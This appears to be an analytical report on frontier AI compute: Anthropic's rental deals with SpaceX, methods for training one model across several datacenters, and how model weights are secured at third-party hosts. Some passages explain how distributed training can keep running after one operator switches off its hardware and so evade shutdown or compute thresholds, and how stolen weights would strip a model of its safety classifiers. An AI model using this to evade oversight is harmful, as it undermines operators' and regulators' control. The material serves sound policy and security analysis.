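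Anthropic has replacement capacity coming, but most of it is due later. The obligations Anthropic lists by year, excluding leases that have not started, rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028. Almost none of the capacity that suppliers still have to finance or build will arrive before October 2027. One replacement of known size is in Hawesville, Kentucky, where the datacenter company TeraWulf has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts for 20 years. That is more power than Anthropic first got at Colossus 1, but Anthropic will still need chips to put there. Cape Fear Advisors gives the delivery dates as late 2027 to early 2028, at least five months after the earlier SpaceX agreement could end.

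Anthropic would probably not give notice in January, since it has nowhere to move that much work. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would end the SpaceX contracts first once its own leased sites open, which seems right for late 2027 or 2028. Notice from SpaceX would be much harder for Anthropic to handle. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. That now looks low, because it equals only a month or two of rent and was estimated before the contracts grew to their present size.

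SpaceX might also use the clause to raise the price. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could cancel if computing became scarcer and offer the same machines at two or three times the rate, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow datacenter construction, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, because SpaceX's income would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap. Anthropic's ability to pay would also limit any increase, since double the rate would be $6.2 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter.

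### The price of speed

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of its total computing bill of $9.9 billion. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17.0 billion, but spending on computing and infrastructure rose 77%. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out items such as donation-matching charges, fell from 19% to 15%. The company attributed the fall mainly to the short-term computing.

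Anthropic's computing bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower if computing had taken the same share of revenue as in the second quarter. This is only a rough estimate of the premium over long-term prices, since it includes any extra computing Anthropic used for research. Nobody was offering computing for immediate delivery at long-term prices, so to spend less, Anthropic would have had to limit its customers further. Its growth was already slowing, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

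Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has said that all $5.0 billion went to SpaceX. Anthropic does not name the suppliers of its short-term computing. SpaceX reported that a "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, or about $5.03 billion, but did not mention Anthropic in that report. On October 29, Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic, citing one unnamed person. Anthropic declined to comment and SpaceX did not respond, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026).

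Customer B's payments support Bloomberg's report. They averaged $1.68 billion a month, between June's $1.25 billion and the $3.1 billion due from December, as expected while SpaceX was still delivering capacity. The near match between the two $5 billion figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic may also have bought short-term computing elsewhere. If Bloomberg is right, SpaceX's argument in June that it did not substantially depend on Anthropic now looks much less credible.

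### Musk's claim to a right of withdrawal

Besides the 90-day clause, which requires no reason, Musk has claimed a right to "reclaim the compute" from any company whose AI does things that "harm humanity". He made the claim on X on the day of the first announcement or shortly after, in posts that Willison reproduces. He also wrote that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He said he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and had been impressed by how they tried to make Claude good for humanity.

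No public contract text supports the claim. The condition was not in the press release, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that it was in the contract. In their filings, both companies describe termination on notice but mention no ground related to harm. Those descriptions are summaries, so the unpublished agreements could still contain such a clause. Musk may also have been overstating a cloud provider's usual right to suspend a customer that breaks the law. On the public evidence, the condition is a statement by SpaceX's chief executive about what he would do and has no known legal force.

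By July Musk was more reassuring. When someone on X suggested that he could "kill" Anthropic, he answered that he would "never cut them off in a way that hurt them badly", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). This was not a contractual promise either, and he had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg in May that he gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years and thought the main risk was that Musk would change his mind.

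### What a landlord could control

A right to withdraw computing over harm would give SpaceX something close to a regulator's power over Anthropic, without a regulator's duties. Musk did not define harm, name anyone to judge it or offer Anthropic a way to appeal. Willison presumed that Musk would decide the criteria himself. If so, Musk would be judging a competitor whose chips his own company could use. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that Musk has warned SpaceX's engineers against wasting GPUs that customers would pay for, so SpaceX's own AI teams already compete with its customers for GPUs.

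One argument for such a right is that an operator can disconnect servers in minutes, far faster than a court or an agency could act. If Claude were doing serious damage from Memphis, most people would want SpaceX to be able to stop it. But that argument supports a narrow emergency power with a stated standard and some outside review, which is very different from what Musk described.

The effect of a withdrawal depends on its speed. Ninety days' notice is long enough to finish a large training run. In the earlier example, 100,000 GB200-class chips reached about 8×10^26 FLOP in that time, eight times the threshold in some laws. Anthropic could also move its work and saved models to Google or Amazon before the notice ran out. Termination on notice is therefore almost useless for stopping a particular run, though it gives SpaceX strong leverage over price and over how many customers Anthropic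 can serve. An immediate cutoff could stop a run, or at least delay it until Anthropic restarted from a saved copy elsewhere. Before the non-cancelable periods end, SpaceX would need contractual grounds for an immediate cutoff or would risk a claim for breach.

Oracle has a strong financial reason to keep OpenAI's machines running. SpaceX has a similar one if Anthropic really provides a third of its revenue, but it has more alternatives. It told the regulator that other customers would take the capacity, and it could use the chips for Grok. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the datacenter "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". This overstates the control that any one supplier has over a company that uses several, but it is closer to the truth when the supplier provides nearly half the computing by price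 and the tenant has no spare capacity.

A court could cut the site's power against SpaceX's wishes. In July 2026 a lawsuit sought a court order to shut down the gas turbines that supply Colossus 2 because SpaceX was allegedly running them without the necessary permits, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险*. Such an order could take away some of Anthropic's capacity because of air pollution, regardless of what the machines were computing.

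### Developers that own datacenters rent too

Having few datacenters of its own may not be the only reason Anthropic rents from a rival, since Meta has built its own for more than a decade and still rents. Press reports in August 2025 put Meta's cloud deal with Google at more than $10 billion over six years. The following month, CoreWeave disclosed that Meta had committed up to $14.2 billion through 2031. In November 2025 another neocloud, Nebius, announced a $3 billion contract with Meta and told shareholders that its available capacity had limited the contract's size. Meta had the money, sites and engineers to build more datacenters, so it rented because it needed computing sooner than it could build it.

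Google shows even more clearly that companies with their own datacenters also split their computing. It designs its own chips, runs one of the largest clouds and supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet it rents computing from SpaceX, a competitor, for about $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027, according to Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*. Google may partly want Nvidia GPUs for cloud customers who don't use TPUs, in which case it is short of one kind of chip.

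Developers therefore seem to split their computing because capacity is generally scarce, while owning capacity affects how much they stand to lose. Google could fall back on its own large fleet if SpaceX gave notice, as could Meta if CoreWeave failed to deliver. If Anthropic lost a supplier, it would have to rely on its other suppliers, three of which also sell or develop models that compete with Claude.

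## Training one model across several sites

A developer that rents from several companies may still train each of its models at one site. The simplest way to spread the work is to train different models at different sites, which need no connection to each other. A developer can also split one model's training by stage, for example by pre-training at one site and doing reinforcement learning at another. This takes a single transfer of the model's weights, perhaps a few terabytes. Running one stage at several sites at once is much harder, because the sites must exchange data throughout the stage.

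Companies that announce "multi-site training" often don't make clear which of these arrangements they mean. The arrangement determines how much of a run any one operator hosts and whether that operator could stop it.

### What happens in a synchronous step

In each step of pre-training, the model predicts the next token throughout a large batch of text, and the software compares the predictions with the real text and calculates a gradient. The gradient has one number for each weight, which gives the direction and strength of the adjustment that would improve the predictions. With two sites, a step goes like this:

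1. Both sites start with identical copies of the weights.
2. Each site takes half of the batch and calculates a gradient from it.
3. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
4. Each site adjusts its weights by the average, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate.
5. The two copies are identical again, and the next step begins.

If the halves are the same size, the average equals the gradient that a single site would calculate from the whole batch, so the split doesn't change the finished model, apart from rounding.

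Without the exchange, each copy would learn only from its own half of the text, and the developer would end up with two different models. Averaging them at the end wouldn't help much, because by then the same weight may play a different role in each copy.

Engineers call this way of dividing the batch "data parallelism". The heavier traffic, between chips that share one copy of the model, usually stays inside one site. In synchronous training, every site waits until all the gradients have arrived, so a slow link or a broken machine at one site delays the others.

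### How long an exchange takes

Consider a model with a trillion weights and a gradient stored at two bytes per weight:

- 10^12 weights × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits
- 16 terabits ÷ 1 terabit per second = 16 seconds
- 16 terabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

Suppose that the calculations in each step take 10 seconds and that the chips stand idle during an exchange.

| How often the sites exchange | At 1 terabit per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
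|---|---|---|
| Every step | Chips work 38% of the time | Chips work 6% of the time |
| Every 100 steps | Training takes 1.6% longer | Training takes 16% longer |

The slower link is impractical for exchanging at every step but usable for exchanging every 100 steps, when the sites wait 160 seconds after every 1,000 seconds of work. Both of the table's assumptions are pessimistic, because a site can start sending the gradient for the model's last layers while it is still calculating the gradient for the earlier ones, and sending four-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would take a quarter of the time.

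The distance between sites matters much less than the capacity of the link between them. Light takes five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through fiber, while a training step lasts seconds. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs, first in one datacenter in Chicago and then with half of the GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. Training across the two sites ran at more than 96% of the single-site speed, even though a signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. The GPUs at each site combined their gradients first, so only the combined result had to travel between the cities, and the software sent it in chunks while the GPUs kept working.

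That test used about 3% as many GPUs as OpenAI's run for GPT-6 Astra. A larger cluster makes the problem harder because it finishes each step sooner but must still exchange a gradient of the same size. Developers can compensate with bigger batches, but beyond a certain size, extra text in a batch adds little.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a design for a far larger run that takes that limit into account. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber and using ten gigawatts of power. Each training step would take just under five seconds. To keep the exchange between sites to about a twentieth of that time, neighboring sites would need a connection of six petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The fiber and switches would cost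 about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the datacenters.

Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power. Long links add points of failure, a network across several states needs many permits, and a future training method might require more communication than the links can carry. But utilities hesitate to build for one very large customer, and requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. By this reasoning, developers will split a run when they can't get enough power in one place.

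### Exchanging every few hundred steps

A developer without such a network can let each site train independently for longer between exchanges. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained small language models this way at Google DeepMind. Each site starts from the same weights and trains on its own data for hundreds of steps. The sites then average the changes in their weights and apply the average to the shared weights as one large gradient. Every site starts the next round from the updated weights.

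For example, if a weight starts a round at 1.00 and one site moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94, the average change is a decrease of 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo also uses momentum, which pushes the weight further if recent rounds moved it in the same direction, and this gives noticeably better models than plain averaging.

The result differs from that of synchronous training because each site calculates most of its gradients from weights that the others don't share. The method relies on the copies staying close to each other within a round. With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched the quality of fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. In the trillion-weight example, a 160-second exchange every 500 steps would add about 3% to the training time.

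*OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an independent reproduction, reports slightly less favorable results. It describes training a 150-million-parameter model with eight copies, as well as a run with workers in three countries. The eight copies caught up with the stronger of two conventionally trained models only at the end, after 88,000 steps, whereas DiLoCo had done so by about 64,000 in the original experiments. Unlike in the synchronous method, adding workers didn't speed up early training.

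DiLoCo's traffic also comes in bursts, and all the sites have to wait for each one. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a version that divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, so the link carries a steady flow. This and the use of four-bit numbers together cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

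Splitting a training run across sites makes the resulting model worse, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that a model trained across eight sites is as good as one trained at a single site with two-thirds of the computation. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the fraction would fall to one-sixth. The loss would presumably be smaller with two or three large campuses, and a company might accept it to use chips it couldn't otherwise combine.

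### Letting sites fall behind

These methods still required the sites to keep pace with each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains without waiting for the rest. A separate program on ordinary processors, the syncer, collects fragments of the weights from whichever learners are ready, merges them and sends back the result. In the merge, it counts learners that have processed more text more heavily. The syncer can proceed with as few as one learner, but waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. A learner that fails can rejoin later from a current copy of the weights.

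The main benefit is that training copes better with broken hardware. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year, one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. In simulations of that failure rate, eight learners kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for a synchronous system that can drop failed chips and continue. The team trained its models on thousands of chips, far fewer than in the simulations.

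*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over real long-distance links. The links carried two to five gigabits per second, so sending one full copy of the weights, at two bytes each, would take 38 to 96 seconds. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. The paper puts the required bandwidth for training across eight datacenters at 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198.

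Gemma 4 models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, slightly below the 64.4% average of those trained conventionally. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found no consistent gap in models of two, five and nine billion parameters, and they report that the comparison becomes more favorable to the new method as models grow. However, a benchmark average is a coarse measure, and it might not clearly show a loss as large as the one Epoch AI calculated for the earlier method.

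All of these models are small by frontier standards. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the five-billion-parameter model in the failure tests, which trained on a trillion tokens, took about 3×10^22 FLOP, less than 1/3,000 of 10^26. The published results are good reason to expect the method to work in larger runs, but they don't show that any developer has trained a frontier model with it.

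Groups that pool computers over the public internet have trained somewhat larger models. Prime Intellect, a startup, used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Its contributors' machines trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for seven, which added 18% to the training time, close to the 16% in the worked example. Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model, and in December 2025 Covenant AI was training one with 72 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest frontier models of the time. The computation used in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that these groups could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

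### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is a form of inference, so developers can spread it across many sites while one other site updates the weights. The generating sites need a reasonably recent copy of the weights and send back text and scores, but they don't have to communicate with each other.

The generating sites send much less data than they receive. An attempt of 10,000 tokens, at eight bytes for each token and its probability, is 80 kilobytes, so 100,000 attempts come to 8 gigabytes and cross a 100-gigabit link in less than a second. A new copy of a trillion-weight model takes 160 seconds to reach each generating site, but the site can keep using the old copy in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that training often tolerates attempts from a model two to five updates old. If the updating site produced a new version every two minutes,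 the generating sites would be at most about three versions behind.

Prime Intellect demonstrated this with INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The generating machines used four times as much computation as the ones that updated the weights. Much of the difference came from discarding groups of attempts with identical scores, which don't show which approach is better. The company ran its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster, so a developer with enough chips in one place may not split the work even when splitting is easy.

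At INTELLECT-2's ratio, the operator of the updating site would host only a fifth of the computation. An operator hosting the generating machines would see a load much like serving customers. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models, but a shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder. The updating site remains a point of control, though its smaller cluster is also easier for a developer to replace.

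The arrangements compare as follows from an operator's side:

| Arrangement | What passes between sites | What one operator hosts | If that operator disconnects its machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Nothing | All of one model's training | That model's training stops |
| Different stages | Weights, once per stage | One complete stage | The stage stops until the developer restarts it elsewhere |
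| One stage, exchange at every step | Gradients | A share of every step | Every site stalls until the developer removes the missing one |
| One stage, with independent learners | Fragments of the weights | A share of the run | The other sites continue with less computing |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights one way, attempts the other | Updating or generating | Losing the updating site stops training; losing a generating site slows it |

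Software that keeps a training run going after a hardware failure would also keep it going after an operator deliberately switched off its share of the hardware. A run that uses independent learners at four companies' sites could therefore continue if any one of the companies were ordered to shut down its part. Each company would also know only how much computing it had supplied itself, so it might not be able to tell whether the whole run had crossed a legal compute threshold.

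### Google's training across its own datacenters

Google has published the clearest evidence of a frontier developer running one stage of training at several sites. *Gemini* (2023) describes how Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs in multiple datacenters. Google grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096, divided the model among the chips within each superpod, and used data parallelism between superpods. It connected the superpods through its own network, which was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training.

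Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, confirmed in DCD's *Training Gemini* that the Gemini training run covered several sites and several clusters within them, but would not say how many. Google also trained across sites on its next generations of hardware. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports synchronous training on several 8,960-TPU pods spread over multiple datacenters. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour.

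"Multiple datacenters" may mean neighboring buildings. Epoch AI estimates from the likely size of the Gemini 2.5 training run that it used between two and 20 pods, and suspects that they were in two to four buildings close together, perhaps all on Google's campus in New Albany, Ohio. Google has not disclosed how far apart the datacenters were. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* described how Google could connect its sites in Ohio, and those in Iowa and Nebraska, to train one model using several gigawatts of power.

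In 2026 Google Cloud announced that it could connect 134,000 of its latest training TPUs within one datacenter, and more than a million across several sites in a single training cluster. The announcement describes what the network supports and doesn't identify a model that used a million chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that Google, Cisco and the chip company Marvell are working on "scale-across" networks, the industry's name for networks that link several sites into one cluster.

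### OpenAI's GPT-4.5

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, on more than one cluster. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, said no single cluster had enough computing available. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said in an OpenAI discussion quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. He was talking about pre-training, so this stage appears to have run in several clusters at once.

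OpenAI has not said how far apart the clusters were or how they were connected. Lockwood's *multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper on power use in which the largest jobs fill most of a datacenter "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid". Such sites may be within one region, but the quotation doesn't identify the ones used for GPT-4.5.

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until a month before the release, so it very probably supplied every cluster, though Oracle may have run some of the machines under their 2024 arrangement. OpenAI went back to a single site, Abilene, for the training run behind Astra. Large new campuses can therefore reverse the trend toward splitting training across sites, at least for a while.

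### Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites

Microsoft has published the most detail about a network for training over long distances. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its first Fairwater AI datacenter, in Wisconsin, to its second, near Atlanta. The two are roughly 700 miles (about 1,100 kilometers) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Light takes around six milliseconds to cover that distance in fiber.

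Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network between its AI sites and more than 120,000 miles of new fiber laid in a year. Earlier in 2025, Scott Guthrie, who runs the company's cloud business, said the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. If a tenth of that were available between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the gradient for a trillion-weight model would cross in 0.4 seconds, or 4% of a 10-second training step. On these figures, exchanging gradients at every step looks practical.

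The network between sites is still far slower than the networks inside them. Each GPU at a Fairwater site has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others. If 100,000 GPUs used those connections fully, they would carry 80,000 terabits per second, 200 times the capacity of the whole long-distance network. So engineers must keep most traffic local and send only combined results between states.

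Microsoft's descriptions of what it runs on this network differ. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Azure, said in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the system runs one complex job, with "a network of sites supporting that one job". Guthrie's technical account emphasizes flexibility, listing pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data production as separate kinds of work that Microsoft can assign across the system. Sites that do different kinds of work can contribute to one model without ever working on the same training step.

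The network was built to pre-train one model in both places at once, and Microsoft may well have done so, but neither account names a model that Microsoft or a customer trained this way. The public evidence for the links is stronger than for any particular run. TechInformed reports that the system serves OpenAI, Microsoft's own superintelligence team and its Copilot products. For any OpenAI run there, Microsoft would operate both sites, so it could see and stop the whole job.

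### No public case of two competing providers

No public evidence shows a frontier developer running one stage of training at two competing providers at the same time. Google and Microsoft each linked their own datacenters, and both sites in NVIDIA's test belonged to Oracle's cloud. The internet projects are a partial exception, since their contributors may well have included customers of rival clouds, but those runs were tiny in comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists training across Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as a possible use of Decoupled DiLoCo but doesn't report that anyone has done it.

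A developer could also use different providers for different stages of training. Anthropic, which trains on several companies' chips, could pre-train a model at one provider, then generate attempts for reinforcement learning at another. Some developer is quite likely doing this, though none appears to have published which providers it used for each stage of a named model.

The network is one obstacle to training a model across sites run by different companies. Microsoft and Google each use their long-distance links to connect their own sites. To exchange gradients between two competitors' sites at every step, a developer would have to get the competitors to join their networks at very high capacity, agree on who pays, and let each other's traffic reach their training clusters. Smaller companies can now buy the equipment for long-distance links. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises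 a system that connects two sites over 83 kilometers, at 136 terabits per second and with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, but one company, the neocloud WhiteFiber, controls both sites.

Methods with infrequent exchanges avoid most of this problem because they can use ordinary connections. Charges for moving data out of a cloud wouldn't prevent training across sites either. At an assumed five cents per gigabyte, each 2-terabyte exchange would cost $100 per site. A 90-day run with an exchange every 100 steps would make about 6,700 exchanges, costing roughly $670,000 per site. Renting 100,000 chips for the same period costs roughly $820 million at Oracle's estimated rate.

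Training one model with two providers would be harder to manage day to day than training it with one. The developer would need both clusters free during the same weeks, and when training went wrong, its engineers would have to work out which provider's hardware or network was at fault. The providers might also use different chips, each needing its own version of the training software. Each provider would hold a full copy of the unfinished model, so the developer would have to trust two companies with it instead of one.

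For now, developers also have little to gain from splitting a pre-training run between competing suppliers. Astra's run took only about a quarter of the chips now at Abilene, and a developer with a second large cluster elsewhere has plenty of experiments, inference and reinforcement learning to run on it. A split would make sense only for a developer that wanted a bigger run than any single supplier could host and would accept some loss of quality or a great deal of engineering. Reinforcement learning will probably be split between suppliers first, because a supplier that only generates attempts needs neither a special network nor machines that match those at the other site.

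## Keeping model weights secure on several companies' machines

A cloud provider needs a model's weights on its machines to train or serve the model. Anyone who copies those weights can run the model without the developer's permission and without any safeguards that are separate from the model. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, gives an example. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation because of its hacking ability. The company's public model, Claude Fable 5, has the same weights but more classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights from a host would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

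### Where the weights are

The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. During training, the accelerators' memory holds many copies, whole or in pieces. The software also saves checkpoints so the job can restart after a fault. A checkpoint includes extra numbers that the training method needs, so it often takes up 12 to 16 terabytes. Developers usually keep several checkpoints on the host's storage.

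Inference requires many copies of a model's weights. If each 72-GPU rack runs one copy, 100,000 GPUs hold about 1,400 copies. When a developer splits reinforcement learning between sites, the sites that generate the model's outputs also receive copies of an unreleased model, possibly every few minutes.

Each new supplier adds its own administrators, repair technicians, buildings and networks. Suppose that each supplier has a 2% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief, independently of the others. The developer's total risk is then:

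- One supplier: 2%
- Five suppliers: 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%
- Four such suppliers and one with a 10% chance: 1 − 0.98^4 × 0.90 = 17%

These probabilities are invented, but they show how one careless supplier can add more risk than four careful ones. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing is coming online at several providers, some with more mature security than others.

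Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists ten notable controls on its weights. For example, a second employee must approve access, and network limits restrict how fast data can leave sensitive environments. A service that produces a million tokens a second sends out about 32 megabits of text per second, at four bytes per token. If the network allowed no more than that, a thief would need nearly six days to send out 2 terabytes of weights, which would give the developer time to notice.

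A developer that trains a model across several sites can't set such a low limit on the links between them. The 100-gigabit link in the earlier example can carry a full copy of the weights in 160 seconds. Many of the ten controls apply to Anthropic's own employees, devices and accounts, so they would do little to stop a technician at the host company who has opened the server.

### RAND's security levels

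RAND, a US research organization, defined five security levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It based each level on the attackers that a developer could probably stop. The last column below summarizes what the long lists of measures mean for a host.

| Level | Attackers | Roughly what a host must provide |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as up-to-date software |
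| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good commercial security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few, closely monitored copies and limits on what any one employee can do |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Strict limits on outgoing data, and protection for weights while chips are using them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, with guarding and vetting to match |

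RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of controlled systems. This is hard to do while selling a model through three clouds that each serve it from many regions.

### Are a host's staff insiders?

In November 2025 a public dispute began over whether Anthropic's promise to protect its weights covers theft by the companies that host them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models with certain dangerous capabilities. Under ASL-3, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers included organized criminals, corporate espionage teams and internal employees. Anthropic excluded state programs that target it specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

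In a footnote to "internal employees", Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights". Until May 14, 2025, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). About a week after the change, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the new standard, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes.

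*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Habryka on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was breaking its security promise. Habryka inferred from the regions where each cloud offers Claude that the weights were in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft datacenters. He reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, the company's espionage team could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of Claude to a machine of its choice, and that a competent team could then extract the weights from that machine. The policy covered corporate espionage teams and made no exception for the companies hosting Claude, all of which also compete with Anthropic.

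Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Habryka asked whether they would hold even if a host's executives backed the theft, and Clinton referred him to the policy's exclusion of sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, at first agreed that such an attack was outside the policy's scope. He later explained that by sophisticated insiders he meant people with authorized access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. He thought Anthropic had promised to resist a host's employees who had physical access to the machines but weren't authorized to access the weights, and his impression was that it could.

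The wording supports Habryka's view of who counts as an insider. The exclusion refers to "internal employees", and Anthropic's published reason for it mentions the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft. The policy also required Anthropic to document how it would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Habryka estimated that a definition including hosts' staff would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought most of the people covered by that definition would still be Anthropic's own staff.

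It is harder to judge whether a host could steal the weights. One commenter said that Nitro, the system Amazon's cloud servers run on, gives Amazon's staff no way to read customers' data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro and found no gaps in that claim. Habryka answered that people with unlimited physical access have a long record of breaking into hardware. He added that Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference recommends protections that most datacenters lack. Both points can be true, because a design that gives administrators no way in may still fail against a team that takes the server apart with management's approval.

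Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would think a theft worth attempting within a year. Another participant put the chance close to zero, since the theft would be a felony against a customer. The lower estimate seems more plausible, because all three companies own shares in Anthropic and earn money from selling Claude. A more ordinary danger is a dishonest employee or a criminal who has broken into a host's network, neither of whom needs an executive's approval.

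### What developers now promise

Anthropic completely rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its industry recommendations include security close to RAND's SL4 for models that could help create novel biological weapons or automate AI research.

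For models that automate research, Anthropic adds that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to protect their weights from each other. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, the recommendation would no longer include protection against the hosts that worried Habryka.

Anthropic has apparently not made clear publicly whether it counts a host's staff as insiders. Its February risk report again defines insiders by their access to systems. According to ai.rud.is's summary, the August report still includes corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 addresses. Anthropic also acknowledges there that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods.

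In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added datacenter physical security and platform security to its goals for July 2027, citing the growth of its own datacenters and of its "bare-metal" deployments, in which it runs its software on a server without a cloud provider's software underneath. Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* covers sites it owns and sites where it is a partner's tenant. At such sites, Anthropic takes on some of the work that Amazon's and Google's security teams do in their own clouds.

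Many AI companies have committed to securing their model weights, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 policies that include such commitments. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has used RAND's security levels since February 2025 and recommends SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Google hosts most of its own work, so it can apply such a level directly to its buildings.

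The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires layered defenses, restricted access and outside audits for highly capable models, presumably at Oracle's sites as well as Microsoft's. In a 2024 essay on secure infrastructure, OpenAI asked the industry for more specific protections: GPUs that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, strong separation between a datacenter's customers, and better physical security. The essay doesn't show which of these protections are in place at Abilene.

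### How confidential computing works

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing protects them during that time too, by keeping them in an area of memory that the host's administrators can't read. The process is roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends encrypted weights to the host and keeps the key.
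2. When a server starts, its chips calculate a fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. Engineers call this attestation.
4. If both are correct, the developer sends the decryption key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
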